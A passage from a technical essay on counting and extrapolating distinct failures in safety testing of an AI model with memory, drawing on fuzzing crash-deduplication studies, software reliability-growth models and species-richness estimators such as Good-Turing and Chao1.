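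### Asking a language model whether two failures match

A language model can compare two failing conversations and classify them as the same failure or different ones. It can use details that an embedding might lose, such as whose allergy the assistant ignored. But checking every pair among 1,000 failing conversations would take 499,500 comparisons, so a team would more likely compare each new failure with one example from each existing class.

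Small errors add up under this arrangement. Suppose the model wrongly matches two different failures in 1% of comparisons, and that its errors are independent. Once the list has 50 classes, a truly new failure has a 39% chance of matching at least one of them by mistake. If the error rate is $\varepsilon$ and every one of $m$ failures is different from the rest, the expected number of classes is about

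$$K(m) \approx \frac{\ln(1+\varepsilon m)}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 100 different failures give about 69 classes and 1,000 give about 240. The last 100 add fewer than ten classes. The discovery curve looks increasingly saturated even though every failure is new.

The opposite error, counting a repeat as a new failure, does less damage if it is random. Each duplicate entry gives later repeats another chance to match, so if the model misses a true match 10% of the time, a failure that recurs 1,000 times typically ends up with only three or four entries. If the model consistently treats a certain kind of rewording as new, the extra entries don't prevent further duplicates, and the curve keeps rising.

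Comparing each case with a growing list also makes the count depend on the order of the cases. Suppose three failures lie at positions 0, 0.25 and 0.5 on a line, and a failure joins a class if it is within 0.3 of that class's first member. If the failure at 0 comes first, the one at 0.25 joins its class, but the one at 0.5 is too far away and starts a second class. If the one at 0.25 comes first, both of the others join its class, and there is one class in total.

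The same thing can happen with AFL, a widely used fuzzer. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) describes its rule for deduplicating crashes. AFL records the jumps between blocks of code that an input causes, and counts a crash as unique if it includes a jump that no earlier crash made or lacks a jump that all earlier crashes made. Suppose three crashes make jumps 1 and 2, jumps 2 and 3, and jumps 1, 2 and 3. AFL counts two unique crashes in that order, but three if the last one comes first.

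### Filtering prompts before they run

Some pipelines also remove near-duplicate prompts before testing to save money. This is riskier than merging failures afterwards, because a removed prompt leaves no transcript to reread.

Two prompts that look alike can expose different failures. "What should I cook tonight?" and "What should we cook tonight?" differ by one word, but the second may lead the assistant to reveal something about the other person. A deduplication filter that compares only the user's message, and not the stored profile, may also delete tests that differ only in the profile.

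Even exact repeats can be worth running. If the assistant fails on a prompt in 40% of attempts, there is a 92% chance of seeing the failure at least once in five attempts. A filter that keeps only one of the five lowers that chance to 40%, even though the assistant has not changed.

Some control of repetition helps when the budget is limited. Wei and colleagues' system discards redundant prompt variants as it searches and requires a minimum level of diversity. Without that requirement, it found 39 vulnerabilities instead of 47 and covered four categories instead of six. A reasonable compromise is to run a random sample of the prompts that the filter rejects. If the rejected prompts reveal new failures about as often as the accepted ones, the filter is too aggressive.

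### Crashes and bugs in fuzzing

Fuzzing offers better evidence about these errors because researchers can often establish how many bugs there were. Manès, Han and colleagues (2019) use the term "bug oracle" in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* for the program that decides whether a run has violated a security policy. Early fuzzers checked whether the program had crashed, which is much harder to dispute than a judge's verdict on a conversation. Developers also fix bugs one at a time, which lets researchers group crashes by cause.

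Klees and colleagues used this history to test two common counting rules. They collected 57,142 inputs that AFL had counted as unique crashes in an old version of cxxfilt, a program that decodes the names of compiled functions. They then ran every input on 812 versions of the program. If an input stopped crashing at a certain version, they attributed the crash to the bug that version fixed. They also read the changes in each of these versions to check that they fixed only one bug, and split one batch of changes into five separate fixes.

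Nine bugs accounted for 57,044 of the crashes, or about 6,300 "unique" crashes per bug. This ratio overstates the error in any single run because it pools many runs, each of which started counting from zero. Klees and colleagues put the figure for one run at roughly 500 crashes per bug, which is still enough to keep a curve of unique crashes rising long after the fuzzer has stopped finding new bugs.

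The second rule, stack hashing, identifies a crash by the most recent function calls in progress when it happened. With three calls per hash, it produced 595 different hashes for the nine bugs, a much smaller overcount. But it also merged bugs, because about 16% of the hashes came from more than one bug. One bug had only two hashes and shared both with other bugs, so a tester who kept one crash per hash could have missed it.

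The number of calls in the hash works like a distance threshold. Klees and colleagues give an example in which one function corrupts a piece of text and the program crashes two calls later. A hash of three calls identifies the bug correctly. A hash of five calls counts it as two bugs if two parts of the program can call the faulty function. A hash of two calls merges it with any other bug that corrupts the text before the same final calls.

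The rule also affected which fuzzer appeared better. AFLFast, a modified version of AFL, found far more unique crashes than AFL but only slightly more bugs, and the difference in bugs was not statistically significant ($p = 0.066$). All of these results come from a single program, so the exact ratios may not hold for other programs.

*FirmReBugger* (Duong, Chesser and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems in firmware, the software that runs directly on small devices. Hardware signals can interrupt firmware at slightly different moments, so one bug can crash with different function calls in progress and count as several. The paper also describes two separate bugs in a gateway device that overwrite the same stored value. Both then crash the program at the same place, so a rule based on crash location counts them as one.

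Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* that the raw number of failures is a poor guide to the number of distinct ones. Whenever a fuzzer finds a bug, their method copies the fuzzer's state and continues from there in several branches. They tested it on 40 pairings of a fuzzer with a program whose bugs they could identify individually. The method triggered bugs more often in 39 pairings, by a factor of up to 29.8, but the average number of distinct bugs rose in only 25 and stayed the same in 15.

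### Grouping an assistant's failures by cause

Grouping by cause comes closest to what developers usually mean by a bug, and it is possible for some parts of an assistant. If a program fails to fetch the health profile before the model answers, engineers can fix the program and rerun every failing conversation. Those that stop failing probably share that cause. Each conversation needs several reruns, because an assistant that fails 40% of the time will pass a single rerun 60% of the time even if the fix does nothing. The chance that it passes six in a row without a working fix is below 5%.

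Klees and colleagues' method works less well for failures inside the language model. It assumes that each fix is suitably small, but retraining a model is rarely a small change. Retraining changes many behaviours at once, so failures that disappear together may have had different causes.

Grouping by cause can still create a plateau if the causes are too broad. If one class were "didn't use memory correctly", almost every new failure of this assistant would fall into it. A plateau can also appear because finding causes takes a long time. Duong and colleagues typically needed 30 minutes to 4 hours to find the cause of a bug. At that rate, 300 failing conversations would take 150 to 1,200 hours, so a team might analyse only some of them, and its curve would flatten when the analysis stopped.

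Duong and colleagues appear to have found a real case. While re-examining one fuzzer's crashes in a door lock's firmware, they found a bug that the fuzzer's developers had not reported. They believe about 1,600 crashes from another, easily triggered bug had hidden it. Evaluations of five other fuzzers on the same firmware had also missed it.

To reduce this work, they write a short check for each known bug, which examines the program's state as it replays an input. A check must match every crash its bug causes and none caused by other known bugs. Any crash that matches no check may come from a new bug. A safety team could write similar checks, such as one for replies that suggest a food the profile lists as an allergy, and first read the failures that no check matches. It would also have to decide how to count conversations with several failures. Duong and colleagues count only the first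 bug that each input triggers, because the program's state is unreliable after that. An early mistake in a conversation can likewise cause later ones, but counting only the first would miss any later, unrelated failure.

### Counts for repair and counts for risk

Klees and colleagues say that what counts as a distinct bug is a subjective question with no easy answer. For an assistant, how finely to separate failures depends on what the team will do with the count.

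Someone planning repairs wants one entry per fix. In the ten conversations, the allergy and statin failures might both occur because the assistant doesn't consult the health profile before suggesting food. One change would fix both, so the repair list would have three entries instead of four. Someone assessing risk would count them separately, because an allergic reaction can kill within minutes, while a statin interaction is usually slower and less severe. They might also split the deleted-information class, since repeating an address could be far more dangerous than repeating a phone number if the user is hiding from a violent partner.

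Herter and colleagues choose fewer clusters partly because every extra cluster means more work for people, and a bug that a coarse grouping hides will probably reappear in a later round of testing and fixing. That makes sense while the team is still fixing and retesting, but it doesn't justify using the same count for a release decision, because after release users may be the ones who encounter the hidden failure.

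No single count serves both purposes well, but a team can produce a coarse count and a fine one from the same transcripts. If the coarse curve is flat while the fine one is still rising, someone should read the latest additions to the fine list. The team has reason to continue testing if those failures have different consequences, but little reason if they are all nut recipes.

### Checking the rule

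The first check is to redraw the curve at many thresholds. At the strictest setting almost every failing conversation counts as new, and at the loosest they all form one class, so some threshold will nearly always produce a plateau. A team that chooses the threshold after seeing the curves can therefore get almost any answer. A plateau that persists over a wide range of thresholds is more convincing than one that appears only at loose settings. The team should compare where each curve flattens as well as its final height.

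One way to test a deduplication rule is to shuffle the failing conversations, apply the rule again, and repeat this perhaps 100 times. The conversations stay the same, so any variation in the final count of classes comes from how the rule handles their order. If the count ranges from 24 to 36, the difference between 29 and 31 classes means very little. Clustering all the failures together at the end and then plotting when each cluster first appeared largely avoids this problem, although new data can change the earlier part of the curve.

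Shuffling doesn't measure the variation between campaigns, which can be much larger. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the number of distinct crash signatures ranged from 1 to 13 across 20 runs of one fuzzer on one program, under the same counting rule.

Neither check shows which threshold is right, so people need to read pairs of failing conversations and decide whether they show the same failure, preferably without knowing how the rule classified them. Finding different failures in one class suggests that the rule undercounts, while finding the same failure in separate classes suggests that it overcounts.

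Checking random pairs of conversations from different classes reveals little about whether a deduplication rule has split failures. Suppose there are 300 failing conversations, ten for each of 30 real failures, and the rule splits each failure into two classes of five. The count is then 60 instead of 30. But only 750 of the 44,250 pairs that lie in different classes are true matches, so 100 random pairs would contain fewer than two on average. Pairing each class with its nearest neighbour would reveal the splits much sooner, because the two halves of a failure will usually lie close together.

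Pairs from within a class have a similar weakness. If two cases of a rare failure sit in a class with 500 cases of a common one, only 0.8% of the pairs in that class mix the two. Huang and colleagues' system selects some cases from the centre of a cluster and some from the edge when describing it, and labellers could compare those instead of random pairs. The team should also sample small classes as often as large ones, or labellers will spend most of their time on the most common failure.

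Anyone who reports the count should state what text the rule compared, the threshold, how the rule treated isolated cases, whether order mattered and how often the labellers disagreed with the rule. They should also give the counts at neighbouring thresholds. For the ten conversations, "four distinct failures at 0.3, nine at 0.1 and two at 0.6" is much more informative than "four distinct failures".

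## Reliability-growth models fitted to a discovery curve

Once a team has settled on a counting rule, it can try to calculate how much higher its discovery curve will go. Software engineers have attempted this since around 1970 with reliability-growth models, which are curves fitted to the failures found during testing and used to predict those still to come. The name comes from debugging, where someone repairs the program each time it fails, so failures become rarer and the program's reliability grows.

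A reliability-growth model takes a list of failure times as input. For a discovery curve, each time is the number of the test in which a distinct failure first appeared. *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability* (Miller, 1991) describes several predictions that engineers can calculate from the fitted curve: the number of failures in a future period, the current failure rate, the time needed to reduce that rate to a target, and the likely wait until the next failure.

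### A curve with a ceiling and a curve without one

Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, proposed one of the best-known models. The expected number of failures found after $t$ tests is

$$m(t) = a\left(1-e^{-bt}\right)$$

where $a$ is the eventual total and $b$ is the rate at which testing finds each remaining failure. The slope of the curve is $b\,(a-m(t))$, so new failures appear in proportion to the number still to be found. This is almost the same as the earlier formula for $S(n)$ with every failure given the same chance $p$ per test, because $(1-p)^n$ is close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small.

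The main alternative comes from Musa and Okumoto (1984), in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*:

$$m(t) = \frac{1}{c}\ln(1+kct)$$

Here $k$ is the failure rate at the start of testing, and $c$ controls how quickly the rate declines. After $m$ failures the rate is $k e^{-cm}$, so each failure found lowers it by the same proportion, about 9.5% if $c = 0.1$. The rate never reaches zero, and the curve rises ever more slowly but has no ceiling. Late in testing, doubling the total number of tests adds about $(\ln 2)/c$ failures, or about 7 if $c = 0.1$.

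Both models treat the actual count as varying randomly around the curve, following a Poisson distribution. The chance that the next $s$ tests reveal nothing new is therefore

$$e^{-[m(t+s)-m(t)]}$$

### Fitting the running example

In the invented example, the assistant with memory has 100 failures, but its pipeline can produce only 30 classes. The table shows the results of fitting the Goel-Okumoto curve by maximum likelihood, which chooses the values of $a$ and $b$ that make the data most probable. For simplicity, the fit uses the expected curve as the data.

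| Tests so far | Classes found | Estimated total, $a$ | Estimated classes left | Classes left that the pipeline can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.5 | 28.4 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| 200 | 27.7 | 29.2 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 500 | 29.9 | 29.9 | 0.03 | 0.1 |

After 500 tests, the fitted model gives a 97% chance that another 500 tests would reveal no new failures, even though 70 of the assistant's failures are missing from the list.

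The forecasts also look successful. The curve fitted after 200 tests predicts 29.2 classes after 500, and the team finds 29.9. The prediction is slightly low because the model assumes that all failures are equally easy to find, but half of the classes here are twice as hard to find as the others. For the same reason, the model slightly underestimates even the total number of classes the pipeline can find.

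The second assistant described earlier, which has only 30 failures, produces the same curve and therefore the same estimate of $a$. The estimate is correct for that assistant but 70 too low for the first one. It also depends on the deduplication rule. If the rule had kept the merged pairs separate, the same transcripts would have given an estimate of 45.

Fitting the Musa-Okumoto curve to the same 500 tests gives $k \approx 0.78$ and $c \approx 0.13$. The fitted curve predicts about five more classes in the next 500 tests, but it fits badly, reaching only 18 classes at test 100, when the team has found 22.5. A team comparing the two fits would reasonably choose Goel-Okumoto. The Musa-Okumoto forecast is not a useful warning, because it is higher only as a result of the curve never ceasing to rise, and it would be just as high for the assistant with nothing left to find.

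### Why a good fit cannot reveal rare failures

The fit does no better in the earlier variant of the example, where the pipeline can reach the other 40 failures but each has only a 0.00001 chance of being found per test. Most campaigns of 500 tests find none of them, and no curve or fitting method could then show from the data that they exist.

Finding one of the 40 missing classes would hardly change the estimate. If one appeared at test 400, the Goel-Okumoto estimate of $a$, the expected total number of classes, would rise from 29.9 to 31.0. The model would then estimate that less than 0.1 of a class was left to find, when 39 were still missing. It treats the late find as an ordinary failure that happened to take a long time to appear.

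Miller and Ariela Sofer studied what can be inferred about a program's future failure rate from its past rate without assuming a particular formula. If testing is random and unchanging and every repair is immediate and perfect, the failure rate falls, the fall slows, and the rate's higher derivatives continue to alternate in sign. Almost any curve with this pattern could describe some real program. They conclude that nobody can justify a forecast based on a single family of curves, and they calculate the highest and lowest extrapolations that the pattern allows.

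In the example, the rate after 500 tests is about 0.001 new classes per test. If we require only that the rate never rises and that its decline never speeds up, the next 100,000 tests could reveal anywhere from about 0.05 to 100 more classes. The lower figure assumes that the rate keeps falling in a straight line to zero, and the upper figure assumes that it stops falling immediately. Adding the next condition in the pattern reduces the upper figure to about 50, but the range still includes the 25 or so classes the team would find if the 40 rare failures exist. Real data would leave more uncertainty, because the team has to estimate the current rate from only a few late finds.

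Miller and Peter Keiller also tested predictions on failure data from 20 programs. They fitted six types of curve to the early part of each record and predicted the number of failures in the rest. They also tried eight procedures that switched between curves according to how well each had fitted or predicted so far. Many of the models gave useful predictions when the required reliability was modest, but none could support the very high reliability needed in safety-critical systems. Keiller and Miller write that the models cannot distinguish a program with one bug left from a program with none, and that nobody had shown the statistical fitting methods to be better than drawing a curve by eye.

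A curve may fit the past well and still predict badly, so Miller describes ways to check the predictions. One check fits the model to the failures found so far, then calculates the model's probability that the next failure would come as soon as it did, or sooner. If the predictions are good, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many failures. An uneven spread can reveal a poor choice of curve. However, a falsely saturated pipeline can pass the check, because all the waits come from that same pipeline. Detecting its ceiling requires comparing the forecast with what a changed method finds.

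### Testing an assistant that nobody repairs

Standard growth models assume that testers choose inputs according to the operational profile, that they keep testing in the same way, and that developers repair each fault as soon as it causes a failure, without adding new ones. Safety campaigns often break all three assumptions.

Many campaigns test a single version of an assistant and leave repairs until later. The discovery curve can still follow the Goel-Okumoto formula, because counting each failure only once has the same effect on the count as repairing it. But the slope then measures only how often testers find new failures and leaves out the old ones, which the assistant continues to produce.

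The fitted slope can be far lower than the assistant's failure rate. In the example, the slope after 500 tests is about 0.0004 new classes per test, but the judge is still flagging an average of 0.45 failures per test, about a thousand times as many. If the failures occur independently, about 37% of tests contain at least one. Mistaking the slope for the failure rate would make a very unreliable assistant seem nearly perfect.

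A report on defence systems by the US National Academies describes models that account for unrepaired failures. These models divide failure modes into Type A, which developers will not correct, often because of cost or feasibility, and Type B, which developers will correct. Repairing a Type B mode reduces its failure rate by an estimated proportion, while a Type A mode keeps its full rate. In a campaign without repairs, every failure mode is effectively Type A.

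According to the National Academies report, growth models generally assume that design improvements are the only thing that changes between tests. Retraining the assistant during the campaign can violate this assumption, because it may repair known failures but also create new ones and change how often the others occur. Suppose retraining after test 500 removes all 30 known failure classes but introduces ten new ones, each with a 0.001 chance of appearing per test. The next 500 tests would reveal 3.9 new classes on average, whereas the old curve predicts 0.03.

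Changes outside the model can have the same effect. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, counts the system prompt, document retrieval, filters and request routing as part of the version being assessed, and warns that changing any of them can invalidate earlier evidence. A team should therefore start a new curve for each version. It can rerun old failing conversations to check the repairs, but should record those results separately.

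Even the number of faults the developers have repaired may be unclear. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, point out that programmers usually identify a fault by the change that fixes it, although many other changes would have worked. Two teams debugging the same program could therefore count different numbers of faults. Frankl and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a failure region, the set of inputs on which a particular change stops the program from failing. Grouping an assistant's failing conversations by the fix that corrects them follows the same idea.

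### Tests chosen to find failures

Frankl and colleagues distinguish debug testing, which looks for faults to remove, from operational testing, which samples inputs as they occur in real use and can therefore estimate reliability. Red teaming and generating simulated users to cover every kind of person are both forms of debug testing.

Debug testing may find more faults than operational testing and still leave a program less reliable, because the failures it finds may be mostly ones that hardly ever occur in use. Operational testing tends to find the most frequent failures first. Frankl and colleagues show mathematically that either approach can lead to better reliability, depending on the program.

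Zhao illustrates this with Edward Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM products. About a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2, ten times as many. A discovery curve would rise by 100 in the first case and by 1 in the second.

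Frankl and colleagues measure a fault only by how often it causes a failure, not by how much harm the failure does. A safety team may still care more about a rare reply that leads to a death than about a common one that annoys people. But to estimate how often users will meet a failure, the team needs to know how common each kind of conversation is, which the discovery curve doesn't record.

A change in test conditions can also distort the curve. In an example from the National Academies, engineers test a system at low temperatures, repair the failures they find, and then test it at high temperatures. Measured reliability may fall even though the system has fewer failure modes than before. Something similar could happen when a team moves from testing single messages to testing conversations lasting several weeks. The curve may start climbing again, and a single growth model fitted to both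 periods would describe neither well.

### Giving less credit to repetitive tests

Chen, Mathur and Rego report in *Effect of Testing Techniques on Software Reliability Estimates* that the choice of testing method affected the reliability estimates from one standard growth model. They suggest adding other test data, such as code coverage, which is how much of a program's code the tests have run.

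Chen, Lyu and Wong (2001) developed this idea into a correction in *Effect of Code Coverage on Software Reliability Measurement*. They argue that every testing technique has a limit to the faults it can reveal in a given system. Once a technique reaches this region of saturation, it finds no more faults. If testers keep running it, the time without a failure grows, which raises a growth model's estimate of reliability.

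The correction counts only a fraction of a test's execution time if the test neither causes a failure nor runs new code. All other tests keep their full execution time. The growth model then uses the adjusted times.

Chen and colleagues calculate the fraction geometrically, using a graph with axes for testing time, code coverage and failures found. The recent rates at which failures have increased with time and with coverage define a sloping plane. An unproductive test adds time but no coverage or failures, so it moves the team's point on the graph off the plane. They project the point back onto the plane and read off the time there, which is shorter than the actual time. The result depends on the units chosen for time and coverage, so they rescale both to similar sizes. The tester must choose how to rescale them, and that choice can affect the estimate.

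They first tried the method on a simulated program with 1,000 nodes, each with some probability of producing an error and passing it on. At one point in the simulated testing, the Goel-Okumoto estimate of reliability was 33.7% too high. These figures imply an estimate of about 0.91 when the true value was about 0.68. Adjusting the times reduced this error to zero and reduced the Musa-Okumoto error at the same point from 12.2% to 0.55%. Somewhat later in testing, the adjustment reduced the Goel-Okumoto error from 29.3% to 2.9%.

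The gains were smaller on two real programs. One landed airliners automatically and had 30 known faults. At the worst point, the correction reduced the Goel-Okumoto overestimate from 100% to 84.4%. The largest Musa-Okumoto error fell from 80.0% to 64.4%. The other program, which the European Space Agency used to describe antenna arrays, had 33 known faults. Its Goel-Okumoto errors fell from between 3.1% and 12.4% to between zero and 2.1%.

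The correction moved these estimates in the right direction, but most of the worst error on the landing software remained. Chen and colleagues drew the inputs for testing and for measuring reliability from the same operational profile. Their experiments therefore don't show how well the method works when the tests differ from real use, as they usually do in red teaming.

A reasonable objection to the method is that discounting tests that run no new code throws away information when the tests are a random sample of real use. A thousand successful tests of that kind are good evidence of reliability, even if none of them runs new code. The correction makes more sense when the tests repeat a narrow set of inputs, which is when a plateau is most likely to be false.

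To apply a similar correction to the running example, suppose that the simulated users show no new behaviour after test 200, and that the team gives each later test only a tenth of its normal credit unless it adds a class. The 500 tests then count as about 230. Refitting the Goel-Okumoto curve gives $a \approx 31.9$, with 2.0 classes still to find instead of 0.03. This forecast is more cautious but still far from the true total. The correction can show that the later tests added little information, but it cannot estimate how many failures the pipeline is unable to find.

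### What could replace code coverage

Code coverage is of little use for a language model, because the model runs largely the same code whether the user asks about a nut allergy or the weather. An assistant with memory needs a measure that changes when the user's situation changes. The following suggestions are untested.

A team could count a test as new if it combines two user attributes that no earlier test combined, such as pregnancy and a prescribed medicine. It could also count types of memory event: storing a fact, correcting it, deleting it, or finding that two sessions contradict each other. Order matters too, since asking for a recipe before mentioning an allergy differs from asking for one afterwards. For behaviour, it could use the groups of similar conversations that Mehri and colleagues used to compare real and simulated users.

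The team would need to check that each coverage measure is related to failures. They could look at whether tests that added coverage in past campaigns found new failures more often than tests that did not. If they didn't, the team would have no clear reason to give less credit to tests that add no coverage. A very fine measure would also be useless, because every conversation would add coverage if each different age or sentence counted as new.

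The larger problem is that testers have no fixed list of user situations to cover, the way they have a list of the lines in a program. The coverage measure would miss shared devices if nobody had thought to list them, just as a persona generator would.

### The same assistant with different users

Even an accurate count of remaining failures would not give the assistant a single reliability figure. Suppose the assistant reveals private information in 5% of conversations on shared tablets and never on private devices. Students use a shared tablet for 1% of their conversations, and families use one for 30%. The failure rate is then 0.05% for students and 1.5% for families. Over 100 independent conversations, a student has about a 5% chance of experiencing the failure and a family has about a 78% chance. The team's discovery curve is the same in both cases because it comes from the same tests.

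Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, make this dependence explicit. They define reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failure, when the tasks come from a stated operational profile. Suppose that a fraction $w_j$ of tasks are of type $j$ and the model succeeds on a fraction $\theta_j$ of them. The probability of completing the next $n$ independent tasks without failure is

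$$R(n) = \left(\sum_j w_j\theta_j\right)^n$$

In their experiments, GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly on one reading test and 55.2% on another. Raising the share of tasks that resemble the harder test from 10% to 90% lowers its average success rate from 87% to 59%, and its chance of completing ten tasks in a row from about 26% to 0.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84% on the two tests, so the same change lowers its average only from 89% to 85%.

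The GPT-4o score on the harder test needs some caution, because GPT-4o is last of four models in the paper's table of results but second in its description of the fitted results. The general point doesn't depend on the exact score, because any model with uneven abilities will be more reliable for some users than for others. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also built their operational profiles from test-set sizes and chosen weights, so the figures don't describe any real group of users.

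Their formula requires independent tasks, and they ran every task in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones. Independence is a reasonable assumption for a reading test but not for the assistant in the running example. If it records an allergy wrongly in March, every recipe it suggests afterwards may be unsafe. The failures then come in clusters, and multiplying the chances for separate conversations gives the wrong answer. Treating a user's whole history as one task would partly avoid this problem, but each task would take much more work to test.

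Zhao adds that users can differ in how they phrase the same request. In a study he cites, changing the format of a prompt without changing its meaning altered the accuracy of one Llama 2 model by up to 76 percentage points. An operational profile that records only the subject of each request would miss these differences in phrasing. Users also have different requirements, so a reply acceptable to one user may count as a failure for another.

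Zhao recommends stating a claim about a particular user group, version and kind of failure. In his hypothetical example, a customer-service assistant is acceptable only if the team can be 95% confident that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of conversations about billing disputes. An estimate of 1.8% would not be enough if the upper confidence limit were 2.9%. Tests designed to find failures can contribute to such an estimate after reweighting, but reweighting cannot supply results for situations the tests never included.

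None of the works named in this section fits a reliability-growth model to safety failures in a language model. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate success rates for fixed models, and Zhao proposes a research programme without testing it as a whole. Whether the Goel-Okumoto or Musa-Okumoto curve predicts new safety failures well is therefore an open question, even if the pipeline stays the same. Teams could begin to answer it by fitting both curves to the first half of each campaign in their old test logs and comparing the predictions with the second half.

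## Estimating undiscovered failures from rare finds

To fit a reliability-growth model, researchers must first choose a shape for the discovery curve. Ecologists surveying insects in a forest can avoid that choice. They catch common species many times, rare ones once or twice, and many others not at all. They then use the number of times they caught each species to estimate how much they have missed.

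Böhme applies the same statistics to testing, treating each test as a captured insect and each distinct failure as a species. He hypothesises that the rare failures testers have found are a guide to those they haven't found. If a campaign has produced many failures exactly once, it has probably missed others that are at least as rare. If every failure has appeared 20 times, more testing with the same pipeline will probably find few new ones.

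The estimates below mostly use $f_1$, the number of failures seen in exactly one test (singletons), and $f_2$, the number seen in exactly two (doubletons).

### The chance that the next test finds something new

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out the basic estimate while breaking German naval codes. Each message used a three-letter group from a codebook, and Turing wanted to know how likely the next message was to use a group that the codebreakers had already seen. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance of a new one after $n$ messages, or $n$ tests, is

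$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

To see why, we can set aside each test in turn and count the failures in it that appear in none of the other $n-1$ tests. These failures are the singletons, so we count $f_1$ new failures over $n$ tests, and the next test should reveal about $f_1/n$ new failures on average.

If each test finds failure $i$ with probability $p_i$, that failure appears exactly once in $n$ tests with probability $n p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Adding this up over all failures and dividing by $n$ gives $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, the expected number of new failures found by the $n$th test. This holds for independent tests from an unchanging pipeline, regardless of how many failures exist or how their probabilities differ.

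The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* tests the estimate on 2,000 simulated messages. They contained 1,009 different groups, 802 of which appeared only once, so the estimate is 802/2,000, or 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a group that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

In the running example, the pipeline can find 30 classes of failure, 15 with a chance of 0.01 per test and 15 with a chance of 0.02. After 500 tests, the expected number of singletons (classes found exactly once) is about 0.5. Dividing by 500 gives an estimate of about 0.1% for the expected gain from the next test. The true value is also about 0.1%.

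No single campaign would produce that figure, because the number of singletons is always whole. About 60% of campaigns would have none, giving an estimate of zero, 31% would have one, giving 0.2%, and the rest would have two or more, giving at least 0.4%. An estimate of zero only means that the sample is too small to measure the chance. A cautious team can count zero singletons as one, which gives 0.2%.

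### A lower bound on the total

The statistician Anne Chao proposed an estimate of the total number of species, now known as Chao1. With $S_{\text{obs}}$ for the number seen so far, it is

$$\hat{S} = S_{\text{obs}} + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

The second term estimates $f_0$, the number of failures that the campaign has missed. Let $\lambda_i = np_i$ be the number of times that failure $i$ should appear in $n$ tests. When $p_i$ is small, the chances of seeing the failure zero times, once and twice are close to $e^{-\lambda_i}$, $\lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i}$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_i^2 e^{-\lambda_i}$. If every failure has the same $\lambda$, the expected counts satisfy

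$$\frac{f_1}{f_0} = \lambda = \frac{2f_2}{f_1}$$

and rearranging gives $f_0 = f_1^2/(2f_2)$.

Real failures differ in how easy they are to find. The ratio $f_1/f_0$ is then the average $\lambda$ among the missed failures, while $2f_2/f_1$ is the average among the singletons. Missed failures tend to be harder to find than singletons, so $f_1/f_0$ is the smaller ratio, and $f_0$ must be at least $f_1^2/(2f_2)$. Chao1 is therefore a lower bound on the total. The bound holds for expected counts, so the estimate from one campaign can exceed the true total by chance.

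| Tests | Classes found | Seen once | Seen twice | Good-Turing estimate | Chao1 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.5 | 9.6 | 6.9 | 9.6% | 29.2 |
| 200 | 27.7 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 2.6% | 29.8 |
| 500 | 29.9 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.1% | 30.0 |

The assistant has 100 failures, but the pipeline can find at most 30 of them. After only 100 tests, when the discovery curve is still climbing, the Chao1 estimate calculated from expected counts is close to 30.

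### From the next test to the next user

Both estimates describe what the same generator, template, judge and deduplication rule would find if testing continued. The 40 failures that the generator and template can't reach contribute no singletons, so they affect neither number.

Suppose that each of those 40 failures arises independently in one real session out of 1,000. The chance that a session contains at least one is

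$$1-(1-0.001)^{40} \approx 3.9\%$$

If the assistant handles 10,000 sessions a day, about 390 of them will include a failure not on the team's list. The Good-Turing estimate of 0.1% is correct for the next test, but it is about 40 times too low as an estimate of how often users will meet an unlisted failure, even before counting failures the judge misses.

More testing widens the gap. After 1,000 tests, the expected estimate falls below 0.001%, and the figure for users is still 3.9%.

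### What the counts cannot identify

The number of failures a pipeline can't reach cannot be estimated from the pipeline's own results. Even when the pipeline can reach every failure, the total can remain unknowable.

Statisticians have studied this problem in capture-recapture surveys, in which ecologists catch animals, mark and release them, and record which ones they catch again. Suppose they trap on an island for two nights and catch 50 animals once and 25 twice. The island might have 100 animals, each with a 50% chance of being caught each night. Or it might have 200, made up of 40 bold ones with a 75% chance and 160 shy ones with a 12.5% chance. Both populations give the same expected catch, but the traps miss 25 animals in the first and 125 in the second.

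A third night would help tell these two populations apart, but for any fixed number of nights, other pairs would still produce matching results. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* finds that reasonable models can predict essentially identical observations from populations of substantially different sizes, and that even very large samples can't show which model is right. Huggins (2001), in *A note on the difficulties associated with the analysis of capture-recapture experiments*, also concludes that when animals differ in how easy they are to catch, population size is not identifiable without extra conditions.

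Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, notes that the problem is obvious if some animals can never be caught, and shows that it persists even if every animal's chance of being caught is above some minimum. An analyst can get a definite answer by assuming one family of distributions for these chances, but can't tell from the data which family is right. A reliability-growth fit produces a definite total in the same way.

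Farcomeni and Tardella, in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, disagree in part. They show that the parameters are identifiable if the analyst uses the unconditional likelihood, which includes the number of uncaught animals in the model. But their estimates of the uncaught share converge to the sharpest lower bound that the data allow, and the true share may be higher.

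Chao's formula gives that kind of bound for the island. For $t$ trapping nights, a small-sample correction multiplies the last term by $(t-1)/t$. Here $t = 2$, so the estimate of uncaught animals is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 50^2/(2 \times 25) = 25$. The estimated total of 100 equals the size of the first population and is half the size of the second.

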